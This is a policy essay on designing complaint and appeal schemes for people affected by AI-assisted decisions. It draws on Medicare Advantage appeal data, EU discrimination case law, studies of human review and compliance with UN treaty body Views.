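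A cheaper rule gets most of the benefit. Whichever organisation first receives a complaint must pass it on, and stays responsible for it until another accepts it. The date of first filing should count for every deadline, so that a complainant does not lose a case while two offices decide who should handle it. Passing on a complaint also means sharing personal data, so the first office should ask the complainant for permission, particularly if the complaint concerns health or a criminal accusation.

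The form itself also excludes people. Several EU surveys found that consumers who are older, less educated, retired, widowed or living alone, or who do not use computers, are especially reluctant to go to court, even over serious losses. A free complaint scheme may deter fewer of them, but an online form would still put some off. Oral filing, by telephone or in person, addresses this. A staff member writes down the complaint and reads it back for the complainant to confirm.

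Taking complaints by phone takes staff time, and the person on the call can leave out important details, so the helper should ideally have no stake in the result. Advice centres, libraries and patient groups can do this work, but they need funding. Chatbots are a free alternative that can help people write well-worded formal complaints, though they may also leave reviewers with more complaints than they can handle.

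### Evidence the complainant does not have

When Arkansas introduced an algorithm to allocate home care hours, many disabled people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, lost a large part of their care. Johnson and colleagues recount that one of them wrote asking the state to turn it off, and that no official could explain the cut. The state did not abandon the algorithm until three years later, after a court had invalidated it. People who must prove that such a system made a mistake will nearly always fail, because the organisation that holds any proof may not understand it either.

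EU discrimination law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Once a complainant establishes facts from which discrimination may be presumed, the other side must prove that there was none. In 1989 the Court of Justice applied this approach in a union's case against the Danish company Danfoss, which paid staff individual supplements under criteria they could not see. The court held that if women earned less on average under such a system, the employer had to prove that its practice was not discriminatory. In 2012 it ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview or a reason. It held that she had no right to know who got the job, but that a court may count a refusal to give any information against the employer.

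A complaint scheme can copy this. The complainant would show that the decision went against them and that a system contributed to it, and give some reason to think it was wrong, such as an incorrect entry in their file. The deployer would then have to produce its record and justify the result. Deployers can reasonably object that justifying a decision can cost more than conceding it, so a generous rule would reward people with weak complaints. The scheme can address this by enforcing the threshold and by deciding against the deployer automatically only when it cannot produce records that it should have kept. The rule matters less where the reviewer investigates for itself, as an ombudsman does, because the reviewer can ask for the file.

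Either way, deployers need to have logged the data that went into the system, its version, the output, any cut-off score, and who acted on the result and when. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to keep the logs that such systems generate for at least six months. That is short, since someone in Pittsburgh who complained as soon as the public learned of the tool could have been asking about a patrol 20 months earlier. A scheme should require deployers to keep logs for as long as people can complain, and to stop any deletion when a complaint arrives. The time limit for complaints should start when the person learns of the harm, with a final cut-off after some years so that deployers don't have to keep everything forever.

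Keeping logs for a long time also creates risks, because records of credit, health or policing decisions attract thieves and may be used for other purposes. Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to disclosure than companies suggest. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. An independent reviewer with the same power could examine a scoring formula without publishing it.

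### Fear of retaliation

Employees, tenants and benefit claimants have to keep dealing with the organisation they complain about. Retaliation is the most common allegation in workers' charges to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Many of those allegations may be unfounded, but other workers can reasonably take them as a warning. Some people resist quietly instead of complaining. Johnson and colleagues mention Amazon drivers who put stickers over the AI cameras monitoring them. This blocked the recording but gave the company no complaint to answer.

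A scheme can forbid retaliation and require the deployer to justify any dismissal or sanction that follows soon after a complaint. It can also keep the complainant's name from the managers involved. Full anonymity helps only with complaints about the system in general, since nobody can reverse a decision about an unknown person. When workers fear for their jobs, it is often better for a union to complain in its own name.

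### Giving up: the Medicare Advantage figures

Health insurance in the United States provides unusually good figures on how many people do not challenge a refusal. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Its insurers require approval in advance, known as prior authorization, for many treatments. Patients and their doctors can appeal a refusal.

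*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, has the latest full set of figures. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%). Patients or doctors appealed about 470,000 of those denials (11.5%), leaving about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers overturned about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7%) in full or in part. The share appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but it is still low given how often appeals succeed.

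The 80.7% probably overstates the share of mistakes among denials that nobody appealed, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Applying that rate to those denials gives 2.9 million wrong denials left standing in one year, which is therefore probably too high. The inspector general of the US health department tested this more directly in a 2022 report. Reviewers examined a sample of denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

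The table uses the 2024 figures to calculate how often people must have appealed if a given share of all denials were wrong. This assumes that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right.

| If this share of denials was wrong | Wrong denials that people appealed | Correct denials that people appealed | Wrong denials left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 71% | 2.5% | about 150,000 |
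| 30% | 31% | 3.2% | about 850,000 |
| 50% | 19% | 4.4% | about 1.7 million |
| 81% | 11.5% | 11.5% | about 2.9 million |

In the top row, patients appeal wrong denials about 28 times as readily as correct ones, which would take remarkably good judgment. In the bottom row, they can't tell the two apart. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and even the lowest one means many people go without treatment or pay for it themselves.

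Some denials overturned on appeal may have been correct given the file the insurer had. KFF points out that an appeal may succeed because the doctor has supplied a document missing from the first request. Counting only true errors would lower the numbers.

Comparing appeal rates and success rates across groups does not show how well people choose which denials to appeal. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, patients and suppliers in 2022 appealed 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won only 26.3%, as one would expect if people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. But among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser members appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while CVS members appealed 19.9% and won more than 90%. Insurers differ in how they deny claims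 as well as in whom they cover.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. These averages exclude urgent requests and weight each insurer by its membership, so comparing them with 2024 figures would be misleading. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate how many people did not appeal.

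The federal data do not record how many of these denials involved AI, but insurers do use the technology. KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* reports that executives of nearly every major health insurer told analysts this year that using AI in coverage decisions would save money. Yet *Top Democrat questions Medicare Advantage insurers on AI claims denials* (Olsen, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Senator Richard Blumenthal still had to ask three of the largest insurers, CVS Health, UnitedHealthcare and Humana, whether they based coverage decisions on AI. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) argues that AI has made these decisions less accurate and more opaque, and that the government should make insurers share more information. The appeal figures can't confirm that AI has made decisions less accurate, but they measure how people respond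 to denials from a large, partly automated system, and they are still the best available guide to how many people would challenge an AI decision.

Medicare Advantage also makes patients less likely to give up, because a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer rejects the appeal. Medicaid plans run by private insurers and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside medical review, and their insurers overturned only 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively, in 2025. The inspector general has suggested that insurers check their own denials more carefully when they expect outside review. The comparison is suggestive at best, since these programmes cover different patients, and UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid without automatic outside review. Automatic referral also costs money and sends the reviewer some hopeless cases.

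A complaint channel does nothing for the 88.5% of denials that nobody appealed. Finding errors among those requires a review that doesn't wait for complaints, such as deciding a random sample of them again. A sample of about 1,000 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within three percentage points, whether the insurer had issued 40,000 denials or four million. An AI deployer could do the same each year at modest cost, provided that the reviewers had not made the original decisions.

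## Running the deployer's own complaint process

A deployer needs a procedure for handling complaints, however well it checks its own decisions. The Digital Services Act already requires all but the smallest online platforms in the EU to run internal appeals. Most other deployers have to design their own process.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to set housing support and, after a reassessment, cuts a tenant's payment by €300 a month. She thinks the system has the wrong income for her.

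### Receiving the complaint and limiting the harm

Within a few days, the city should confirm that it has the complaint, name someone the tenant can call, and give the date by which it will decide. An automatic email can do part of this, but somebody also has to read the complaint and work out what it is about. Staff may mistake a complaint about an AI system for a computer problem and pass it to technical support, whose job is to check that the software runs. If it does, they close the case as "technical", and nobody asks whether the tenant should have lost the money. A sign of this is a large share of complaints closed without being upheld or rejected. The simplest prevention is to let only someone who can change the decision close the complaint.

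If waiting would do harm, the city should keep paying the old amount until it decides the complaint. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, partly because people without an income would struggle to challenge the decision. The city can suspend every contested cut automatically, or only on request. Automatic suspension protects people who do not know they can ask, but some people will then complain just to delay a correct decision.

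Making complainants repay if they lose discourages weak complaints, but it also frightens people with good cases. US Medicaid patients who appeal in time can usually keep their care during the appeal, though the state may reclaim the cost if they lose. Where few complainants ask for a decision to be suspended, fear of repayment is one likely reason. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) scores appeal procedures from zero to three. A procedure gets two points if it is effective and officials suspend sanctions during the review, and three only if the state also bears the cost of its errors.

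Suspending a decision during a complaint doesn't help someone who was refused a loan. An employer can still keep a rejected applicant under consideration while it reviews the decision, and a bank that has frozen an account on suspicion of fraud can let the holder pay rent while it keeps blocking large transfers.

### Retrieving the record

The city should copy the logs for the tenant's case on the day her complaint arrives. Rerunning the case weeks later can't replace them, because the provider may have updated the model by then, and a correct answer from the new version would not show that the old version answered correctly.

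If the file holds only the final score and not the inputs, the reviewer will be guessing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical chain of errors involving Avola, a decision-support tool in Dutch welfare administration. A check against a government database fails, and the caseworker misses the failure because colleagues and managers regard the tool as simply applying the law. A reviewer could catch that error only if the record showed that the check had failed.

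The provider may hold some of the record. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends that businesses use their influence, especially when buying a system, to make providers cooperate with remedies and supply documentation that supports explanation. A deployer that leaves these requirements out of the contract will have to rely on the provider's goodwill when a complaint comes in.

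*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over automated benefits systems and records how much evidence the challengers could see. Challengers with full access to the evidence won the Idaho and Arkansas cases about Medicaid algorithms, while an administrative challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system, in which the challengers had no access, failed. These outcomes don't prove that access wins cases, because a strong case can itself force disclosure. California also reversed mass lockouts of unemployment claimants who could see none of the evidence.

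### Choosing a reviewer who can say no

EU data protection authorities have said since 2018 that human intervention in an automated decision means review by someone with the authority and competence to change it, who looks at all the relevant data, including anything new from the complainant. The reviewer can be a colleague of the original decision-maker, who knows the work but has to keep working with them, or someone in a separate unit, which Abiri favours. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers need training on cases where the answer is known to be wrong, and that reversing a decision must not damage their careers when managers measure them by throughput.

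Targets can ruin this step even where no AI is involved. In 2017 it emerged that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had a target for staff reviewing benefit decisions to uphold 80% of them. They upheld 87.5% in the year to March 2017, while tribunals found for the claimant in around two-thirds of the disability benefit appeals they heard. People with strong cases are more likely to go on to a tribunal, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a gap that wide should have caused concern.

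A reversal rate close to zero is the best-known sign that reviewers are upholding decisions without properly examining them, but an accurate system would also produce few reversals. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to show that a system unduly swayed a reviewer when nobody knows what the unbiased outcome would have been.

### Whether human review corrects errors

Michigan provides a large but crude comparison of fraud findings made with and without human involvement. From 2013 to 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. When the state re-examined the cases, it found that about 85% of some 40,000 findings the system made alone were wrong. Where staff had taken some part, about 44% of some 22,600 findings were wrong, which still amounts to thousands of false accusations. Human involvement may have halved the error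 rate, or staff may have received the cases with better evidence.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Untrained people reviewed matches from commercial facial recognition algorithms, and at the strictest setting they caught about 80% of the false ones. Their sensitivity, a measure on which zero means guessing, was about 1. By the standard formula, people who catch 80% of false matches with that sensitivity would also reject roughly 44% of the correct ones, so a reviewer who often disagrees with the system is not necessarily a good reviewer. Stricter settings also left fewer false matches, but those were harder to spot. A complaint can supply evidence that isn't in the images, such as the bank records that placed Angela Lipps in Tennessee.

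Reviewers can make worse decisions when they see the system's answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people who saw a risk score were no more accurate, and in some conditions widened racial disparities, because they anchored on the score. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when helped by a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

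The best field evidence is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of suspected child maltreatment in a US county. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate, and for a random set of families they could consult an algorithm's risk score from 1 to 20. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Workers did not follow the score mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though no trial group tested that directly.

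These were first decisions, so the trial does not show that complaint reviewers would do as well. But it suggests that the workers were helped by having information the algorithm lacked, being free to ignore the score, and discussing each case as a group. Complaint review can copy all three, starting with the complainant's own account. To limit anchoring, the reviewer should read that account and the file, then write down a provisional view before looking at the system's output. For the tenant, that means checking her payslips before looking at the score. This takes longer and is probably unnecessary for a simple data error.

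Reviewers can also use a different tool to check the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt claims that the debtor has not contested. Reviewers using it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, and their review times for the various legal requirements fell by 24% to 34%. Such an assistant points reviewers to documents, which is safer than giving them a verdict, but a deployer should not build it on the model that made the disputed decision.

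Correcting an error usually takes more work than confirming a decision. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analysed 27 appeals handled by an e-commerce company. The 19 that succeeded took an average of 4.89 investigative steps, against 2.00 for the rest. The sample is tiny, but the direction of the difference is plausible, and it means that a quota of cases per hour gives reviewers an incentive to refuse appeals.

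Deployers can also use reversals to check their own accuracy claims. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) applies this check to platforms that remove users' posts. If a platform removes a million posts and says that 99% of the removals were right, it is claiming about 10,000 mistakes. If appeals then overturn 15,000 removals, and those reversals are correct, the claim must be false. Few reversals would not confirm the claim, since they may just mean that few people appealed. The check also misses errors when the system, the reviewers and the auditors all misread the rules in the same way, so someone from outside should decide part of the sample again.

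### Deciding, explaining and repairing

The deployer should publish a deadline for answering complaints and treat a missed deadline as a refusal, so that the complainant can take the case elsewhere. British financial firms generally have eight weeks, after which the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service even without an answer. Deployers can game a deadline by requesting more documents and not counting the time they spend waiting for them. A short average response time alongside many cases marked "awaiting information" is a sign of this.

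The decision letter has to contain reasons the complainant can use. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. This is harder when a human made the final decision, because the complainant also needs to know how that human used the system's recommendation. "We reviewed your case and the decision was correct" gives the complainant none of this information, and identical wording in hundreds of letters suggests that nobody reviewed the cases. For the tenant, a useful letter would state the income figure, where it came from, why the reviewer preferred it to her payslips and what evidence would change the result.

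Sometimes the problem is the rule, even when the figure is correct. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, who stressed that explanation and contestation achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values of trustworthy AI. A reviewer who can correct data but not question a rule should at least be able to refer the rule to someone who can change it.

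If the city upholds the complaint, it should restore the payment, pay the arrears and cover any costs that the cut caused, such as a late-rent charge. A deployer may be tempted to offer a small "goodwill" sum instead, because it can then avoid admitting an error or correcting the record. Many such payments alongside few admitted errors suggest that this is happening. If the city rejects the complaint, its letter should name the independent reviewer and give the reviewer's address and the deadline. If few rejected complainants go to the reviewer but most of them win there, the deployer is probably either hiding the option of review or wearing people out.

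The last step is to find out why the error happened. Staff should record whether it came from the data, a rule, the model or a colleague, and then search the files for other people affected by the same fault. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used averaged income data to establish welfare debts. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that it could not do so from that data alone. The department let those rulings stand for the people concerned but did not apply them to everyone else, and the scheme continued until late 2019. Providers also need to know what caused an error. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) presents a compliance toolkit in which development teams set up complaint procedures as part of monitoring a system after release.

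### What people regard as a fair review

People's views of fairness affect whether they complain and whether they accept the answer. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose eight times each between two hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features. The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that people chose a system.

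| Feature | Change in probability of choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +28.7 |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

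An appeal mattered no more to job seekers when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. It should have mattered more if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value procedure partly for its own sake, so a more accurate system is no substitute for a right to appeal. But these were stated preferences, and the researchers did not tell participants how well the appeal worked. Some may have assumed that it would seldom change anything.

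Perceived fairness also depends on the kind of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises a 2018 US experiment in which people judged algorithms and humans about equally fair at scheduling work, but algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) warns that simply having human oversight may not make a decision seem fairer. Wang and colleagues also cite research on rejected borrowers, who cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out.

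Older studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that people regard a process as fairer when they have a chance to speak, even if it comes too late to affect the decision. A deployer could therefore score well in satisfaction surveys with a polite review that corrects nothing, so it should never use such surveys as evidence that its decisions are right.

### Testing the process against Principle 31

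The usual benchmark for such procedures is Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding text from 2011. Its eight criteria came out of pilot projects at five companies, according to Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms*. The wording, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 31*, is abstract enough for almost any company to claim that it complies. The UN human rights office gives practical suggestions for each criterion (OHCHR, 2021). The table draws on them to turn each criterion into a question whose answer an outsider could check.

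| Criterion | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Can managers whose decisions are in dispute influence the reviewers' jobs or budget? | Reporting lines, budget control, rules on moving between the two teams |
| Accessible | Do all affected groups complain? | Complaints per 1,000 refusals, by language, age and channel |
| Predictable | Does each stage finish when the deployer promised? | Share of cases that met each published deadline |
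| Equitable | Can complainants see and answer the evidence before the decision? | Share of cases in which the deployer disclosed the file in time |
| Transparent | Can an outsider find out how many complaints succeeded? | Published counts of complaints, rejections with grounds, outcomes and average duration |
| Rights-compatible | Do people get an adequate remedy without giving up other claims? | Sample of settlements, checked for adequacy and waivers |
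| Source of continuous learning | What did the deployer change because of a complaint? | Dated list of changes to data, rules or models |
| Based on engagement and dialogue | Did users or their representatives shape the process, and does anyone talk to complainants? | Changes that they asked for and obtained; share of cases with a conversation |

A deployer could pass most of these tests and still reject valid complaints, because only the sixth concerns the outcome. It should therefore add a ninth test, in which outsiders decide a sample of rejected complaints again.

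OHCHR's *Improving accountability and access to remedy* (2020) drew on more than 100 interviews and found that few non-state complaint mechanisms were fulfilling their intended role, and that the remedies they gave were "usually partial at best". In a 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council, the office noted that many technology companies have no direct relationship with the groups most at risk, especially in the global South, and that repeated requests for advice exhaust the few civil society organisations they do consult. The criterion on dialogue is therefore harder to meet for a technology company than for a mine next to a village, and paying the organisations for their time would be a sensible start. According to the summary in University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the office's June 2026 report recommends that oversight bodies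 protect the right to contest AI-assisted decisions and that states remove excessive trade-secret claims that block access to justice.

### Whether a deployer can judge itself

The reasons to start with the deployer's own process are mostly practical. The city already has the file, so it can settle the tenant's case quickly, with an hour's work. According to the 2020 report, these mechanisms can also help people whose grievance gives them no legal claim.

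However, a deployer that handles its own complaints has an interest in the result. The commentary to Principle 31 states that a business cannot legitimately "be the subject of complaints and unilaterally determine their outcome". It calls for agreed solutions, with an independent third party where adjudication is needed. This need not rule out internal decisions, since a deployer can properly admit that it was wrong, but its rejection of a complaint should never be final.

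Supporters of internal review reply that an independent reviewer changes the deployer's incentives, but whether it does depends on how many people take their rejected complaints to the reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that upholding a good complaint costs a deployer €300, that the outside reviewer charges it €700 a case, and that the reviewer would uphold 80% of the good complaints. Each wrongly rejected complaint that reaches the reviewer costs the deployer €940 on average (€700 plus 80% of €300). If only 10% of these complainants go to the reviewer, wrongly rejecting a complaint costs an average of €94, compared with €300 for upholding it. Wrongful rejection saves the deployer money until about 32% go to the reviewer (300 divided by 940).

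Automatic referral, as in Medicare Advantage, raises that share to 100%, and wrongly refusing a complaint then costs the deployer three times as much as deciding it correctly. After the British benefit reviews, claimants could go to an outside tribunal, but only by filing a new appeal. Deployers also care about their reputation and their customers, which the calculation leaves out, so some will behave better than it predicts. A scheme that cannot afford to refer every rejected complaint could refer only those where refusal does the most harm, such as complaints about losing housing support, and charge the deployer a higher fee for the cases it loses.

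## Choosing between advisory findings and binding rulings

Suppose the tenant takes her rejected complaint to an independent reviewer, who finds that the city used the wrong income figure. She can enforce a binding ruling in court, but the city is free to ignore an advisory finding.

A person harmed by an AI system would seem better off with a binding ruling than an advisory finding, though a binding ruling may not be enforced. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, who played a leading part in drafting Europe's human rights convention, argued in 1949 that recommendations would not protect people's rights and that Europe needed a court. But the City of Vienna refused to enforce the binding decision CK had obtained. Advisory schemes are easier to set up, because organisations accept them more readily and they often don't need a new law.

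The UN treaty bodies are a good test of how much advisory findings can achieve. They have issued non-binding Views since the 1970s, and many of the European states that receive these Views also receive binding judgments from the European Court of Human Rights on similar complaints.

### From complaint to Views

Eight UN committees accept complaints from individuals, each under its own treaty. The Human Rights Committee, the busiest, has 18 members and monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state can join the covenant without accepting the complaint procedure. By March 2026, 175 states had joined and 116 had accepted the procedure, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026).

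The complainant writes to the UN human rights office in Geneva. The committee can register the complaint if it names its author and concerns a state that accepts complaints. Victims normally have to file the complaint themselves or authorise someone else to do so, unless they are missing, detained or dead. The committee sends the complaint to the government, which has six months to answer in writing. The complainant can comment on the answer, and the two sides may exchange further submissions. The committee almost always decides on the written submissions alone, in private.

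The committee also has to decide whether the complaint is admissible, meaning whether it can be examined at all. Complainants must have tried the available national remedies, given enough evidence to support their claim, and complained about events that happened after the state accepted the procedure. The committee can't take a case while another international body is examining the same matter. It usually decides admissibility together with the merits.

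Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, puts the average wait for published Views at four years, which is too long for someone facing deportation to a country where they risk torture. The committee hearing the complaint can therefore ask the state for interim measures, such as letting the person stay until the committee decides. The committee considers ignoring such a request a breach of the state's obligations under the complaint procedure, but France, Japan, Norway and Russia have denied that these requests bind them.

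In its Views on a complaint, the UN Human Rights Committee sets out the facts and arguments and decides whether the government broke the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. If it did, the committee describes the remedy the government owes and asks it to report within 180 days on what it has done. The committee's *Follow-up progress report on individual communications* (2025) counts 1,765 Views from 1979 to July 2024. The committee found a violation in 1,516 of them, or 86%.

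At the session that ended in March 2026, after the UN's funding crisis had led to the cancellation of the previous autumn's session, the committee found violations in all 34 cases that it decided on the merits. But it also declared 11 complaints inadmissible and discontinued 20, so about half of the cases it closed ended in a violation. The 86% figure is therefore not the share of complainants who win.

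### How often states carry out Views

Most governments regard the UN Human Rights Committee's Views, its findings on individual complaints, as non-binding. The committee tried to strengthen their status in a draft of its General Comment No. 33, which described it as the covenant's "authentic interpreter" and asserted an obligation to respect its Views. Germany replied that Views could not be legally binding, the UK objected that the committee was not a court, and the United States urged it to withdraw the draft (Kanetake 2017, *UN Human Rights Treaty Monitoring Bodies Before Domestic Courts*). The final version of 2009 contains only a duty to cooperate with the committee. Some lawyers still argue that Views bind indirectly, because the treaty obliges states to provide remedies. An advisory reviewer for AI complaints should not expect its findings to become binding just because it declares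 that they are.

Ullmann and von Staden (2024), in *A Room Full of 'Views'*, introduced a dataset of all published decisions that UN treaty bodies made on individual complaints from 1979 to 2019. More than 1,400 of these decisions found a violation. They scored each of those for compliance, based on what the government and the complainant later wrote to the committee. In OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, Ullmann reports an overall compliance rate of between 19% and 39%.

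The rate varies so much mainly because researchers can count only full compliance or also give credit for partial compliance. Suppose that governments carry out two of ten findings in full and do half of what the committee asked in another four. The first method gives a rate of 20%, and the second gives 40%.

Rates fell in the early 2000s, when the committees began issuing many more decisions. They recovered in the early 2010s and then levelled off at around 40%. That figure is presumably based on the more generous count, since the average for the whole period is at most 39%. Ullmann takes the stable rate as a sign that states have not turned away from the system, even if some governments have become more hostile to it.

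States comply more often, and faster, when their public administration is competent and independent, and more still when civil society groups are free to press the government. The states that comply most include Switzerland, Finland, Uruguay, Panama, Sierra Leone and Namibia, so compliance is not confined to rich countries or to one region. The evidence for some of these states is very limited. Schoner, who counted the Human Rights Committee's findings against repressive states up to 2016, lists only one against Sierra Leone. Uruguay has dozens, but many date from the early 1980s, when it was a dictatorship, and a later government may find it easier to remedy its predecessor's wrongs than its own.

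Ullmann compares these rates with other researchers' figures for two regional courts whose judgments are binding. States carry out 50–60% of the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights but only 14% of those of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The Inter-American Court apparently does worse than the UN committees despite its binding judgments, which suggests that binding force alone does not determine compliance. The comparison is rough, because the courts and committees deal with different states and different cases. The Inter-American Court also tends to order many measures in one judgment, and a government that has carried out nine out of ten would still not count as fully compliant.

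Some non-compliance has little to do with whether a decision is legally binding. Governments obey regional courts most readily when ordered to pay money, but payment is the remedy they are least likely to provide after UN committees issue Views (their findings on individual complaints). This is probably because most of these committees seldom specify an amount.

### A court and two committees judging the same states

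Von Staden's *Institutional Overlap and Comparative Effectiveness* offers a closer comparison. It covers findings of torture or other inhuman treatment through 2019 against 21 European states. Each had lost at least one such case before the Human Rights Committee or the UN Committee against Torture, and 19 had also lost such cases before the European Court.

Von Staden relied on each system's own judgment of whether the state had complied. The Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives, judges compliance with the court's rulings. It closes a case once the state has paid any compensation and taken the other steps needed for the victim and to prevent a repeat. The two UN committees assess the responses to their own findings.

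The study separates threatened harm from harm already done. In a typical case of threatened harm, a state plans to deport someone, and the court or committee finds that the person would risk torture on arrival. In a case of harm already done, police may have beaten a prisoner, or the state may have failed to investigate.

| Type of finding | European Court: carried out | Two UN committees: carried out |
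|---|---|---|
| Threatened harm | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 72.7% (64 of 88) |
| Harm already done | 36.4% (544 of 1,493) | 15.2% (12 of 79) |
| Harm already done, without Russia | 56.8% | 26.5% |
| All findings | 37.3% (568 of 1,521) | 45.5% (76 of 167) |

The bottom row is misleading because it puts the UN committees ahead overall, although they do much worse than the court on harm already done and about as well on threatened harm. Threatened harm, which states usually remedy, accounts for more than half of the committees' findings and about 1% of the court's. A scheme that mostly hears easy cases can have a higher overall implementation rate than one with stronger powers.

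Whether a ruling is binding makes no visible difference to compliance when harm is only threatened. When harm has already occurred, states are more than twice as likely to carry out the court's judgments as the committees' findings, whether or not Russia is included. But states still fail to carry out most of the court's judgments when Russia is included.

### Cost, democracy and supervision

Von Staden explains this pattern partly by how much compliance demands of the state. A state that has not yet deported someone only has to drop the plan, issue a residence permit and perhaps pay for the person's upkeep. By complying, it also avoids becoming known for sending people to be tortured. After the harm has happened, the state has to admit it, and may have to investigate its own police, pay the victim or improve its prisons. Governments that want to avoid expense or embarrassment do the easy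 parts and leave the rest. Research on the EU's Court of Justice found that governments likewise corrected the case they lost without changing the general practice. The Australian department behind Robodebt treated its tribunal defeats the same way.

How democratic a state is also matters. Azerbaijan, Russia and Ukraine each had at least ten judgments against them, carried out few, and had the lowest average democracy scores in the study. Russia alone received 856 of the court's 1,521 judgments and had carried out 19.2% of them. Many concerned the wars in Chechnya or police brutality, which the government tolerated or intended, so these binding judgments required officials to act against their own policy. The pattern is less clear for the UN findings, since Spain and Germany appear not to have carried out any of theirs. But each had only a handful, and some count as failures because nobody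 reported what happened.

Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland have carried out the most advisory UN findings, and all three rank near the top internationally for the rule of law. A strong attachment to the rule of law could in theory have the opposite effect and make a state less willing to follow advice, because its officials put legally binding decisions first. Ireland's Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2002, calling it "patently unacceptable" that a committee's Views should prevail over a court's concluded decision.

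UN committees' findings on individual complaints are formally advisory, but authorities in Sweden, Denmark and Switzerland have a legal route for acting on them. Under Sweden's Aliens Act, someone whose deportation an international complaints body has found unlawful must receive a residence permit, unless there are exceptional grounds for refusing. Denmark's Refugee Appeals Board regularly reopens asylum cases after a UN committee finds against the state. In Switzerland, such a finding can count as new evidence.

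Supervision also differs. The UN committees must press for compliance with their own findings and can do little more than publicly express disappointment. The Committee of Ministers cannot force a state to comply either, short of expelling it from the Council of Europe. But its members are governments, and a government may care more about criticism from other governments than from experts. Von Staden bases this point on interviews about another UN procedure, in which states review each other's human rights records, so the evidence is indirect. The European Court is also better known, and its judgments get more press coverage.

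The comparison therefore can't show whether the court did better on harm already done because of its binding force, supervision by other governments, publicity or a mixture of them. A reviewer with binding powers but no effective supervisor or public profile may achieve much less than the court.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The court's 71.4% rate comes from only 14 judgments, so two different outcomes could have made it 57% or 86%. Most people facing deportation who turn to the court ask for interim measures and never reach a judgment. The court issued well over 5,000 interim measures between 2005 and 2021, most of them in deportation or extradition cases, but nobody systematically reports whether states obeyed them.

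Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland account for 80 of the 88 UN findings on threatened harm. They had only six findings between them about harm already done, too few to show whether they would also carry out expensive remedies. Their record of compliance could reflect how cheap the remedies were, how well the countries are governed, or both. Von Staden calls the evidence tentative and did not run a regression, which could in principle have separated these factors.

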